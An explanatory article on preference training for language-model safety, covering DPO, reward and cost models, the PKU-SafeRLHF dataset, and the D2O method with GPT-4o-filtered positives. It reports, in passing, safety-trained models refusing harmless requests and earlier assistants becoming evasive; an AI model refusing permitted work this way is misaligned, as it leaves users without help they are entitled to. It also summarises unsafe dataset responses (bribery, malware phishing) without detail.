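# Selecting positive examples with a stronger model in safety training, and how far AI judgements of quality can be trusted

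## How preference training uses good and bad examples

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model first learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text, and developers then fine-tune it on sample instructions and answers so that it responds to requests. In preference training, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark one of each pair as better, and adjust the model to make the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. Training on ordinary prompts this way makes a model more useful, and training on prompts that invite harm is one of the main ways to make it safe.

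Even the better responses in safety data are often flawed. One remedy is to train only on responses that pass a check by a stronger model, meaning one more capable than the model being trained. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Negating Negatives*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to check responses and training Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on those that passed. Phi-3-mini's helpfulness score rose considerably and its harmfulness score barely changed. Interpreting this result requires knowing what makes a response "better", how training uses it, and what the scores measure.

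### A preference pair

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one a positive example and the other a negative example. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these are usually called the "chosen" and "rejected" responses.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical pair from its safety dataset. A user whose company is facing a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A recommends paying through an intermediary and disguising the source of the money. Response B warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer with experience of such suits. The annotators labelled A unsafe and B safe, and ranked B higher on both harmlessness and helpfulness, so B is the chosen response.

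In another pair from the same paper, the user wants to break into a government database and steal classified information, and both responses recommend deceptive emails that carry malware. The annotators labelled both unsafe, at the highest of three severity levels. They still had to rank them, because the guidelines require a safety ranking even between two responses of equal severity, unless the texts are nearly identical. They ranked response B as less harmful. "Chosen" means only that annotators ranked a response above the other in its pair, so a developer who trains on the harmlessness ranking will use B as a positive example, even though it outlines how to hack a government.

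How often both responses in a pair are unsafe depends on which model wrote them. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected pairs in three rounds and trained their model for safety after each. Both responses were unsafe in 13,687 of about 31,300 pairs in the first round, and in 1,973 of 33,300 in the third. Some training methods also use the safety labels to correct the data. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) describe SafeDPO as swapping the two responses when only the chosen one is unsafe, and discarding the pair when both are. SafeDPO would therefore discard the hacking pair, while ordinary preference training doesn't swap responses or discard pairs based on safety labels.

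### Reward models

A reward model is a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on preference pairs so that the chosen response gets the higher number. In the usual formulation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point, the probability that people prefer response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

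$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Predicted preferences depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change them. A helpfulness score of −12 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself, and can be meaningfully compared only with other scores from the same reward model.

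In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method of preference training, the language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to get higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. RLHF works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Here it is an average over all the pairs in the dataset, and for a single pair the DPO loss is

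$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *y*_w is the chosen ("winning") response and *y*_l the rejected ("losing") one.
- *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y* after the prompt.
- *p*₀(*y*) is the probability of the same response under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.
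- β is a positive number that the developer sets. It governs how tightly the training ties the model to the reference. Duan and colleagues used 0.1.

Each fraction is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model before training, so it exceeds 1 if training has made the response more likely. β times the logarithm of the fraction serves as a reward, so Rafailov and colleagues did not need a separate reward model.

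For the bribery pair, both fractions equal 1 at the start of training, so the expression inside σ is zero and the loss is about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the response about the lawyer and halves the probability of the response about the intermediary, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β at 0.1.

The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model, has two parts. One raises the likelihood of the chosen response and the other lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. A weight multiplies both parts, so that training changes the model more when its implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. No term in the formula measures harm, so DPO raises the likelihood of B in the hacking pair in the same way that it raises the likelihood of the advice to see a lawyer.

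Training does not always make the chosen response more likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. In the bribery example, the loss would reach the same 0.626 if the lawyer response became half as likely and the intermediary response an eighth as likely. The lost probability would go to responses outside the pair. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's likelihood likelihood displacement. Cherednichenko and Klypa observed it when they trained Google's Gemma-2 on PKU-SafeRLHF: the likelihood of the chosen responses dropped sharply under both DPO and SafeDPO. Across the eight model families they tested, the two methods made models much safer, but the models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. A positive example is therefore a response that training is meant to make more likely, and how much the model learns from it has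 to be measured.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave the field its working definitions of "helpful" and "harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, and a harmless one politely refuses to aid a dangerous act. The paper also describes how the two conflict whenever a user asks for help with something harmful. An assistant can avoid this conflict by refusing everything, but *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that one that always answers "I don't know" is harmless and completely useless. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues' own earlier assistant had become evasive because the people rating it rewarded evasive replies.

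Dai and colleagues deal with the conflict by asking annotators for two rankings. Their example is a user who wants to become a serial killer. A refusal wins on harmlessness, while a reply that starts to explain how wins on helpfulness, since it does more of what the user asked. From the helpfulness rankings they train a reward model. From the harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe labels they train a "cost model", whose score rises with harm. The labels give the cost model something that an ordinary reward model lacks, a meaningful zero: unsafe responses should score above it and safe ones below. (In the cost model's data the "winning" response is the more harmful one, which is easy to misread.)

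The two scores don't have to conflict, though, because safe responses can still vary a lot in how helpful they are. The guidelines that Ji and colleagues gave their annotators compare two refusals to explain how to hurt someone with sulfuric acid. One only apologizes, while the other explains the danger, adds first aid for acid on the skin, and suggests professional help. The fuller refusal counts as more helpful. This is also how the lawyer response could win the bribery pair on both rankings.

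Duan and colleagues took their harmfulness score from Dai and colleagues' cost model and their helpfulness score from the matching reward model. On held-out pairs of responses, the cost model ranked the two correctly about 70% of the time and the reward model about 74%. For general reward, a rough measure of overall quality, they used two other reward models trained on broader preference data.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

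Much of the evidence on positive examples in safety training comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University. Ji and colleagues describe a version with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 prompt-response pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, and most of those were written under instructions to produce questions that a model should not answer. So many of the responses are bad because they were written by small models from Meta's Llama family that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions but had no safety training.

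The labelling has two stages. Annotators first judge each response together with its prompt against 19 categories of harm, from insulting people to endangering national security, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. A response can be safe even if the question is dangerous. Annotators rate the severity of unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe. In the second stage, they see two responses to one prompt and rank them separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They also give a single overall preference, for researchers who want to study the trade-off between the two.

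The labels come partly from OpenAI's GPT-4, which suggested a label and an analysis for each item. The human annotators then weighed these suggestions against the text. GPT-4 also made the first quality check on a fifth of each batch. Ji and colleagues used GPT-4 because human annotators had been inconsistent even after extensive training.

Duan and colleagues used an earlier release in their experiments. They report 333,963 labelled responses and 361,903 comparisons, the same totals that Ji (2023) gives in *BeaverTails* for PKU-SafeRLHF's sibling dataset. The project's release notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, date version 1.0 to June 2024 and list joint human and AI labelling as one of its new features. The later quality checks are therefore weak evidence about the data that Duan and colleagues used. They drew one random pair from that data for each of 14,016 training prompts and kept 1,582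 prompts for testing.

### Four jobs for a stronger model

The idea of using one model to supervise another's training developed over a few years. In 2021 Askell and colleagues mentioned in passing that models trained to rank responses "can be used as filters", though they wanted to use them as reward models. A year later Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers using a short list of written principles, the "constitution". A model then compared pairs of responses for harmlessness, while people still provided the helpfulness labels. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether a large model could replace human raters, either by comparing two answers or by grading one alone. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with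 each other. But they tested it on general conversation, and the question set they wrote covers subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, with no category for safety.

In papers on the subject, the term "AI feedback" tends to cover several different uses of a stronger model. The bribery prompt helps to distinguish them.

A stronger model can write examples for training a weaker one. The developer sends the prompt to the stronger model and adds its reply to the training data, usually as the positive example.

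In labelling, the weaker model writes two responses and the stronger model marks the better one. Training then uses the better response as the chosen example and the other as the rejected example. If both responses explain how to pay a bribe, one of them still becomes a positive example.

In filtering, the weaker model writes several responses, the stronger model checks each one, and the developer keeps those that pass. The stronger model writes none of the responses, so if they all explain how to pay the bribe and the filter correctly rejects them, the prompt yields no positive example.

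*Evaluation.* After training, the developer gives the model a similar request, and the stronger model scores the reply. This score informs the developer's view of the model but doesn't change the model itself.

The same mistake has different effects in each job. Suppose the stronger model mistakes a reply for a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though it gives advice on bribery two sentences later. In labelling, the harmful reply may be marked as the preferred one in its pair. In filtering, it enters training as a good example, an error called a false acceptance. In evaluation, the mistake makes the trained model look safer than it is. If one model both filters and evaluates, the error can go unnoticed, because training encourages the same replies that the evaluation will wrongly pass.

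Duan and colleagues spread these jobs over several models. The model being trained wrote most of their positive examples. GPT-3.5 labelled pairs for one of the methods they compared with their own, and GPT-4 scored each trained model's replies against those of the untrained model. GPT-4o did the filtering in only one experiment, on Phi-3-mini, and all four scores reported for that experiment come from reward models.

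## The view that safety comes mainly from rejected examples

Duan and colleagues designed their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), to work without human-labelled positive examples. They argue that a bad response is much easier to recognise than a good one because a single clear fault is enough to make it bad. A good answer to a dangerous request has to avoid every kind of harm, and people disagree about what else it should do. They also cite psychological research on negativity bias, the tendency to notice bad things more readily than good ones, and conclude that human labels are cheaper and more reliable for negatives. They assume that a model fine-tuned on instructions can already give helpful answers, so safety training mainly has to teach it what to avoid. Because D2O is meant to work without good positives, the GPT-4o filter in their Phi-3-mini experiment was optional.

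### An audit of the chosen responses

The case depends on human-labelled positives being poor, so Duan and colleagues audited two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's older HH ("helpful and harmless") data. They call a chosen response noisy if a toxicity classifier flags it or if it is more harmful than the rejected response. In one pair they print, a user asks how to cut a neighbour's brake lines, and the chosen and rejected responses differ mainly in which tool they recommend.

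Both responses are unsafe in 47.08% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, so from these DPO can learn only which unsafe response annotators preferred. Only the rejected response is unsafe in 37.24% of pairs, and both are safe in the remaining 15.68%.

Duan and colleagues then ran the chosen responses through a toxicity classifier from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF. In their table and main figure, it flags 33.88% of the chosen responses in HH and 8.03% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF, but their appendix text swaps the two numbers. The same classifier flagged 40.71% of all PKU-SafeRLHF responses. If it flagged only 8% of the chosen ones, it must have flagged about 73% of the rejected ones, which is far more than the 46.65% it flagged among responses that annotators had labelled unsafe. The 33.88% may therefore belong to PKU-SafeRLHF, as the appendix states.

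Other checks also found little difference between chosen and rejected responses. A reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 55% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. GPT-4 rated it better in 47.60% of those pairs and in 34.49% of HH pairs. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels more often, at 56% and 54%. The two judges differ by almost 20 points on HH, so these rates reflect the judges as well as the annotators.

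The audit provides much weaker evidence about negatives. Duan and colleagues take the 46.65% figure as support for the human labels, but it also means the classifier disagreed with annotators about more than half of the responses they had called unsafe. Either the classifier misses a lot of harm, and the figures for positives are too low, or many negatives are mislabelled. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the noise in negatives, so their claim that negatives are cleaner than positives rests on the psychology and the training results.

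### Why rejected examples are not enough alone

If the positives are bad, the obvious fix is to drop them. The DPO loss for a prompt then becomes

$$\text{loss} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

and the only way to reduce it is to make the rejected response *y*_l less likely. The formula doesn't specify where the lost probability should go. A polite refusal would do, and so would gibberish. Harmful answers also consist mostly of ordinary words in ordinary sentences, so a model that learns to avoid them can lose its ability to write ordinary sentences too. Duan and colleagues call this catastrophic unlearning. Safety scores can hide this kind of damage. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama-3.1 with DPO at a very low β of 0.01, its answers became so poor that its attack success rate no longer measured safety.

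Duan and colleagues' own experiments show a milder effect. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA, and scored it with the cost model described earlier, on which lower is safer. One of their baselines, gradient ascent, directly lowers the likelihood of the rejected responses, with material from the question set TruthfulQA as a counterweight. It reduced the harmfulness score only from 1.36 to 1.21. They describe the result as catastrophic unlearning, but the model's helpfulness and general knowledge scores barely changed, so it seems to have learned very little.

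The loss above, which uses only negatives, brought harmfulness to −0.91. Full DPO, which adds the human positives, reached −1.02, and helpfulness was also nearly the same. The model did not collapse. This supports Duan and colleagues' view better than a collapse would have, because it suggests that the human positives contributed almost nothing.

### The D2O loss

D2O fills the empty place with responses that the model wrote itself. For one prompt, the loss is

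$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p(y_i)}{p_-(y_i)} \;-\; \alpha\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_+(y_l)}\right)$$

- *y*_l is a response that annotators labelled unsafe, and this is the only human label in the formula.
- *y*₁ to *y*_K are self-generated samples. Duan and colleagues used *K* = 11.
- *p* is the model in training, as before.
- *p*₋ and *p*₊ are two reference models. The first is meant to be relatively harmful, such as the model before safety training, and the second relatively safe and helpful, such as the model from the previous round.
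- β sets how strongly training raises the samples, and α how strongly it lowers the negative. Both were 0.1.

The experiments used the original Alpaca as both reference models to save computation. With one sample instead of eleven, the formula would then be the DPO loss with a self-generated sample as the chosen response. Duan and colleagues also derive an implicit penalty for drifting from the reference, either by generating text that the reference rarely generates or by no longer generating text that it often generates. They credit this penalty with protecting the model's general abilities.

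Duan and colleagues placed one of eleven "moral instructions" adapted from *Constitutional AI* before each question, so the samples differ slightly from the model's ordinary answers. Most of the instructions tell the model to avoid harmful content, and one asks for the tone of a caring friend or therapist. Eleven samples for each of 14,016 prompts gave 154,176 positive examples. In training, the model sees the question without the instruction, so it learns to give by default the answers it previously gave when told to be careful.

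Averaging is supposed to protect training from the occasional bad sample. Suppose one of eleven answers to the bribery prompt explains how to pay the official. D2O gives it one eleventh (9%) of the upward push, the same as each harmless answer. DPO on eleven separate pairs, each with the same negative, would give it more, because DPO puts most weight on pairs that the model separates poorly. Training that pushes down the negative will tend to push down a similar sample too, which leaves that pair poorly separated. If the implicit rewards are −1 for the negative and the harmful sample, and 0 for the ten harmless ones, the harmful sample's pair has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.27 each, so the harmful sample receives about 16% of the upward push.

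Averaging can't help if most of the samples are harmful. Duan and colleagues assume that the samples are "non-negative", but a later method, in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), includes a check. It generates several candidates per prompt, uses reward and cost models to build the pairs, and discards the prompt if no candidate is safe.

### The claimed bound over DPO

Duan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer D2O. They claim that the preference probability it learns is an upper bound on the one that DPO learns. Let *z* be the implicit reward of one sample minus that of the negative. D2O averages the *z* values and then applies σ, whereas DPO applies σ to each *z* separately. The claim is that

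$$\sigma(\text{average of } z) \;\ge\; \text{average of } \sigma(z)$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function (one that curves downwards). The logistic function σ is concave only for positive *z*. For two samples with *z* at −4 and 0, the left side is σ(−2), or 0.12, and the right side is the average of 0.02 and 0.50, or 0.26. The stated inequality is therefore false in general, and it can fail when the model still ranks the negative above some of its samples, which are the cases where correction matters most.

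The corresponding statement about the loss is true. D2O's loss is never higher than the average DPO loss over the same samples, as long as α equals β and both methods use the same reference model, because the logarithm of σ is concave for every *z*. In the example, D2O's loss is 2.13 and the average DPO loss is 2.36.

The two formulas assign different losses to the same model, so a lower loss doesn't by itself mean a safer model. Only an experiment can show which formula trains a better one. When Duan and colleagues moved the average outside the logarithm and kept everything else in D2O the same, harmfulness rose from −4.27 to −3.39, and the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model fell from 61.82% to 58.72%. If these numbers are right, averaging inside the logarithm helps, but not dramatically. There is some doubt about them because the same harmfulness, helpfulness and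 general reward scores appear in another of the paper's tables for a different variant, which updates both reference models during training. One of the rows may have been copied by mistake.

### Results on Alpaca-7B

These are the main results from Duan and colleagues, with some of their ablations (runs that remove one part of the method). Higher is better for every measure except harmfulness, where lower is better. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4, told to prioritise harmlessness, scored the trained model's answer above untrained Alpaca's.

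| Training | Positives | Negatives | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | General reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | – | – | 1.36 | −11.86 | −2.77 | – |
| Fine-tuning | Human-labelled | – | −0.35 | −12.18 | −2.39 | 35.08% |
| Fine-tuning | Self-generated | – | −1.44 | −13.53 | −2.18 | 40.71% |
| DPO loss, negatives only | – | Human-labelled | −0.91 | −13.49 | −2.03 | 34.32% |
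| DPO | Human-labelled | Human-labelled | −1.02 | −13.39 | −1.97 | 32.43% |
| DPO, full dataset | Human-labelled | Human-labelled | −3.16 | −13.28 | −1.49 | 40.20% |
| DPO | AI-labelled | AI-labelled | −0.73 | −10.43 | −1.95 | 45.45% |
| DPO | Self-generated | Human-labelled | −2.97 | −11.88 | −1.91 | 52.40% |
| D2O | Self-generated | Human-labelled | −4.27 | −13.17 | −1.37 | 61.82% |
| D2O, no moral instructions | Self-generated | Human-labelled | 1.09 | −12.45 | −2.68 | 21.81% |

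D2O comes out safest, and its win rate is almost double that of DPO on human pairs. It even beats DPO on the full dataset, which has about twenty times as many human-labelled pairs. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at Alpaca's level, while fine-tuning on the self-generated positives alone cut that score from 38.61 to 27.03. The pattern was similar on Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba, where D2O reduced harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81 and DPO only to 4.30. (A low win rate doesn't imply that the model usually lost. In the run without moral instructions, GPT-4 rated 80.22% of answers as better than Alpaca's or equal to them.)

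However, helpfulness fell from −11.86 to −13.17, a drop that Duan and colleagues call "non-negligible". Some of the drop may come from how the reward model defines helpfulness, since a detailed answer to a harmful question can count as helpful. Fine-tuning Alpaca on the rejected responses raised both its harmfulness, to 2.77, and its helpfulness, to −10.72.

In the two DPO runs with human negatives, replacing the human positives with self-generated ones lowered harmfulness from −1.02 to −2.97 and also improved helpfulness. Duan and colleagues conclude that the human positives were limiting DPO's performance. That seems right for a dataset of this size, although the full-dataset run shows that DPO can still learn a good deal from noisy pairs if it has enough of them.

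The results give much less support to the broader idea that safety comes mainly from negatives. Apart from the full-dataset run, every row with human-labelled negatives uses the same negatives, yet harmfulness in those rows ranges from 1.09 to −4.27, depending on the positives and how the loss used them. The most informative ablation is in the last row, where D2O without the moral instructions barely improved on untrained Alpaca and did worse than training with no positives at all.

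A likely explanation is that the samples act as an anchor. If they came from the model exactly as it stands at each step, pushing them all up would cancel out on average, because a model can't make everything it writes more likely. Samples from the original Alpaca, which are what most of the data consists of, pull the model back towards Alpaca. Without moral instructions, that means back towards harmful answers. With them, the samples pull the model towards something better while the negative pushes it away from something worse. The totals fit this account: self-generated positives alone reached −1.44 and human negatives alone −0.91, while D2O, with both, reached −4.27. (The positives-only run was ordinary fine-tuning at a much higher learning rate, so the three figures are only roughly comparable.)

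Some other design choices mattered less. Leaving out the samples the model wrote during training, and relying on those prepared beforehand, changed harmfulness only from −4.27 to −4.21. The number of samples affected helpfulness more than safety. With one sample, D2O was already safer than DPO on human pairs but considerably less helpful, and performance peaked at nine samples.

D2O had a lower harmfulness score than DPO on the same data (−4.27 against −2.97), but the difference in loss may not explain the whole gap, because Duan and colleagues trained DPO for three passes through the data and D2O for one. The scores are also sensitive to the settings. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced D2O's harmfulness score to −6.22, a bigger change than the gap between the two methods. The researchers kept β at 0.1 because it gave the best general reward.

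The cost model was also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels, and the same dataset supplied the negatives. A method that trains a model away from responses labelled "unsafe" will naturally do well when scored by such a cost model. Duan and colleagues therefore also had two college students rate the answers that Alpaca, D2O and DPO on the full dataset gave to 200 test prompts. The students didn't know which model wrote which answer. They rated harmlessness and helpfulness on three-point scales, and their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). They rated D2O the most harmless and about as helpful as DPO on the full dataset, so D2O's safety gain is unlikely to be just a quirk of the cost model. But they didn't rate DPO with self-generated positives, so their ratings can't show whether averaging adds anything, or how much of the gain came from the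 negatives.

### Human labels and AI labels

Duan and colleagues also argue that negatives labelled by people are more useful than negatives labelled by AI. To produce the AI-labelled pairs, Alpaca wrote two new responses to each prompt and GPT-3.5 picked the less harmful one. DPO on these pairs reached a harmfulness score of −0.73, much worse than the −2.97 reached by DPO with human-labelled negatives and self-generated positives.

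But the positives changed as well. Alpaca wrote them under moral instructions in the better run and without them in the AI-labelled run. The ablation that removed those instructions shows how much difference they can make.

DPO on human-labelled pairs is a closer comparison, and the AI labels did better on most measures. With AI labels, harmfulness was slightly worse, at −0.73 against −1.02, but helpfulness was much better, at −10.43 against −13.39, and the win rate was 45.45% against 32.43%. However, the responses differed as well as the labels. Alpaca wrote both responses in every AI-labelled pair for this run, while the human-labelled ones came from the dataset. The gain in helpfulness could come from training on the model's own writing, from GPT-3.5's choice of labels, or from both. GPT-3.5 would have to relabel the same PKU-SafeRLHF pairs to separate the two effects. The experiment gives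 little reason to think that people identify negatives better than a model does, and GPT-3.5 was a weak judge by current standards.

### Later work on negatives

Alpaca had no safety training and was weak even by 2024 standards, so it had a lot of harmful behaviour to unlearn. The gains were marginal on Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft had already put through preference training. Later research has tested the roles of chosen and rejected responses more directly, though mostly on tasks other than safety.

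Some researchers still think negative examples matter most. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that what makes an answer "better" depends on the user and the context and can never be fully specified, whereas prohibitions are separate, finite and checkable. Cheng argues that as prohibitions accumulate, the remaining answers should be approximately acceptable. As evidence, Cheng cites D2O and a study in which penalising wrong answers to mathematics problems, without rewarding right ones, worked as well as standard reinforcement learning.

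Mathematics is a favourable case for learning from rejected examples, because wrong answers are clearly wrong and a capable model already gets some answers right. Safety labels are less clear-cut, as the disagreement between classifier and annotators suggests. An assistant could also obey every prohibition by refusing everything. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may need positive examples, and proposes using negative examples only for safety and accuracy. Cheng describes D2O as learning only from dispreferred samples, but this description omits the 154,176 positive examples that Alpaca wrote under moral instructions.

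The strongest evidence against this view comes from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt by quality, then varied one side of the pair while holding the other fixed. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, rejecting the second-best response instead of the worst lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6.

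Pan and colleagues also derive the model that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss completely:

$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\left(\frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *p*_w(*y*) and *p*_l(*y*) are how often response *y* appears among the chosen and among the rejected responses. Making the rejected responses worse changes little if the chosen ones never resembled them. Pan and colleagues did not test safety, but the formula helps to explain Duan and colleagues' results. If hacking advice appears about as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, the ratio is near 1 and the model keeps whatever tendency it had to give such advice. Flawed chosen responses therefore cancel out the effect of the rejected ones, and a developer can fix this by cleaning up the chosen responses.

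Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, find that rejected responses dominate the DPO loss, which may seem to contradict this. But they regard that dominance as a fault, because it hinders DPO from making the chosen response more likely, so they limit the influence of the rejected response. Cherednichenko and Klypa address a similar problem in safety training by penalising large changes in the likelihood of either response. Across their benchmarks, their method made models nearly as safe as DPO did, without DPO's extra refusals or loss of quality.

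At least one developer has recently concentrated on the chosen responses in its safety pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of positive example, refusals written by people and refusals the model wrote when instructed to refuse in a system prompt. The developers adopted the model's own refusals, which they produced much as Duan and colleagues had used moral instructions to produce their samples.

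## The view that positives chosen by a stronger model are worth adding

D2O doesn't need good positives, but Duan and colleagues expected them to help. They tested this by adding answers checked by GPT-4o when they trained Phi-3-mini. Other researchers have used stronger models, reward models or written policies to select positives, and some report large gains in safety.

### Adding checked answers to D2O

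The D2O loss works the same way wherever its positive samples come from, so a developer can add a new source without changing the formula. Duan and colleagues describe the source as a mixture:

$$\text{source of positives} = a_1 p_1 + \dots + a_N p_N + a_{N+1}\,\hat{p}$$

- *p*₁ to *p*_N are versions of the model from different steps of training.
- *p̂* is a fixed collection of prompts, each with a high-quality response.
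- *a*₁ to *a*_{N+1} are the weights of the sources, and they add up to 1.

The experiment on Phi-3-mini filled the collection and used it in this way:

1. Phi-3-mini writes answers and then corrects them itself.
2. GPT-4o examines the corrected answers, and the good ones go into the collection.
3. Each positive comes from one of the sources, with a probability equal to that source's weight. A version of the model writes a new response, while the collection supplies a stored one.
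4. D2O averages over all the positives for the prompt and contrasts the average with the negative, as before.

If the collection had a weight of 0.2, for example, about two of every eleven positives would be checked answers. Each would get the same upward push as an unchecked sample. GPT-4o's verdict only determines whether an answer enters the collection, so an answer that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one. Duan and colleagues describe the check in one sentence and don't report the weights or how many answers passed.

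These are the results, with some of the other runs on the same model. Lower is better for harmfulness and higher is better for the rest.

| Training of Phi-3-mini | Positives | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | General reward 1 | General reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −14.93 | −4.02 | −0.24 | 2.37 |
| Fine-tuning | Human-labelled | 0.96 | −0.71 | −2.17 | 2.18 |
| Fine-tuning | Self-generated | −15.50 | −0.80 | −0.19 | 2.59 |
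| DPO | Human-labelled | −14.64 | −5.10 | −0.38 | 2.29 |
| D2O | Self-generated | −15.13 | −2.16 | −0.38 | 2.53 |
| D2O with GPT-4o filter | Self-generated, some checked | −15.35 | 0.78 | −0.07 | 2.67 |

Adding the checked answers raised helpfulness by 2.94 points, from −2.16 to 0.78. The change of sign has no meaning, but a gap of 2.94 means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 95% of the time. The gain of 0.31 in the first general reward corresponds to about 58%, and the drop of 0.22 in harmfulness to about 55%, which is close to chance.

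Duan and colleagues say they expected this pattern. They think negatives contain the harmful information that a model has to lose, and positives give it more guidance about what people want. They suggest using the original D2O when the focus is safety, and adding filtered positives when helpfulness matters more.

The helpfulness scores fit this reading quite well. DPO and D2O both used human-labelled negatives, but DPO with human positives made Phi-3-mini less helpful, while D2O with self-generated positives made it more helpful. The harmfulness scores are a poor test of this reading because Phi-3-mini was already very safe by this measure, and D2O lowered its score by only 0.20. The checked positives lowered it by another 0.22, about as much as D2O itself had. The lowest score, −15.50, came from fine-tuning on self-generated positives with no negatives. That run also reached a helpfulness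 of −0.80 without any filter, so GPT-4o's check may not account for all of the gain.

The best argument in the table for checking positives is the run that fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on the human-labelled ones. It took harmfulness from −14.93 to 0.96, which is on the unsafe side of the cost model's zero. DPO trained on the same chosen responses and did far less damage. In DPO the rejected response often has the same fault as the chosen one, so the two pushes partly cancel, whereas fine-tuning simply imitates whatever the annotators chose. (The fine-tuning run also used a learning rate a hundred times higher.)

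Helpfulness rose in that run too, to −0.71, so a higher score can mean either better answers or more compliance with harmful requests. Harmfulness didn't rise in the GPT-4o run, so better answers are the likelier explanation for its score. But the test prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which consists mostly of requests for things a model shouldn't provide, so Phi-3-mini may have learned to refuse more usefully without getting better at ordinary work such as editing a letter.

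### Why selection can teach a model anything

Selection lets a model learn from answers it wrote itself. Training it to make a random sample of its answers more likely would produce updates that cancel out on average, but selected answers are not a random sample, so their updates need not cancel.

Suppose a quarter of Phi-3-mini's answers to a dangerous prompt explain the danger and offer real help, and the rest are flat refusals. If GPT-4o passes only the first kind, a model that imitated the answers that passed perfectly would give the better kind every time instead of a quarter of the time. But if Phi-3-mini never wrote such an answer, GPT-4o would have none to select.

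Pan and colleagues make a similar point about DPO. According to one of their theorems, a training step doesn't change the likelihood of a high-quality response that never appears in the preference data. This can't be literally true of a neural network, because an update aimed at one response shifts many others. But DPO has no direct signal to raise the likelihood of a response that isn't in the data. Pan and colleagues conclude that developers who filter data should keep enough very good responses in it, as well as clear preferences.

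### How far chosen responses limit the result

The formula that Pan and colleagues derive for a fully trained DPO model also suggests that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can be. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to the distribution of the chosen responses, so the trained model's responses are exactly as good as the chosen ones.

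The ceiling is less strict at the β of 0.1 that many developers use. The formula then raises the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency to the tenth power. If a kind of answer is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, its probability would rise 1,024-fold relative to a kind that is equally common in both. Real training stops well short of this, but DPO can still amplify even a mild preference of the judge used to filter responses.

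Their third result concerns a developer who prepares the chosen responses in advance, perhaps with a stronger model, and takes the rejected ones from the model as it trains. For small β, the gradient is then approximately

$$\nabla\,\text{loss} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\text{average of } \log p(y_w) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. The second, the KL divergence, penalises the model for drifting from the reference. The rejected responses drop out because they are a fair sample of the model's own writing.

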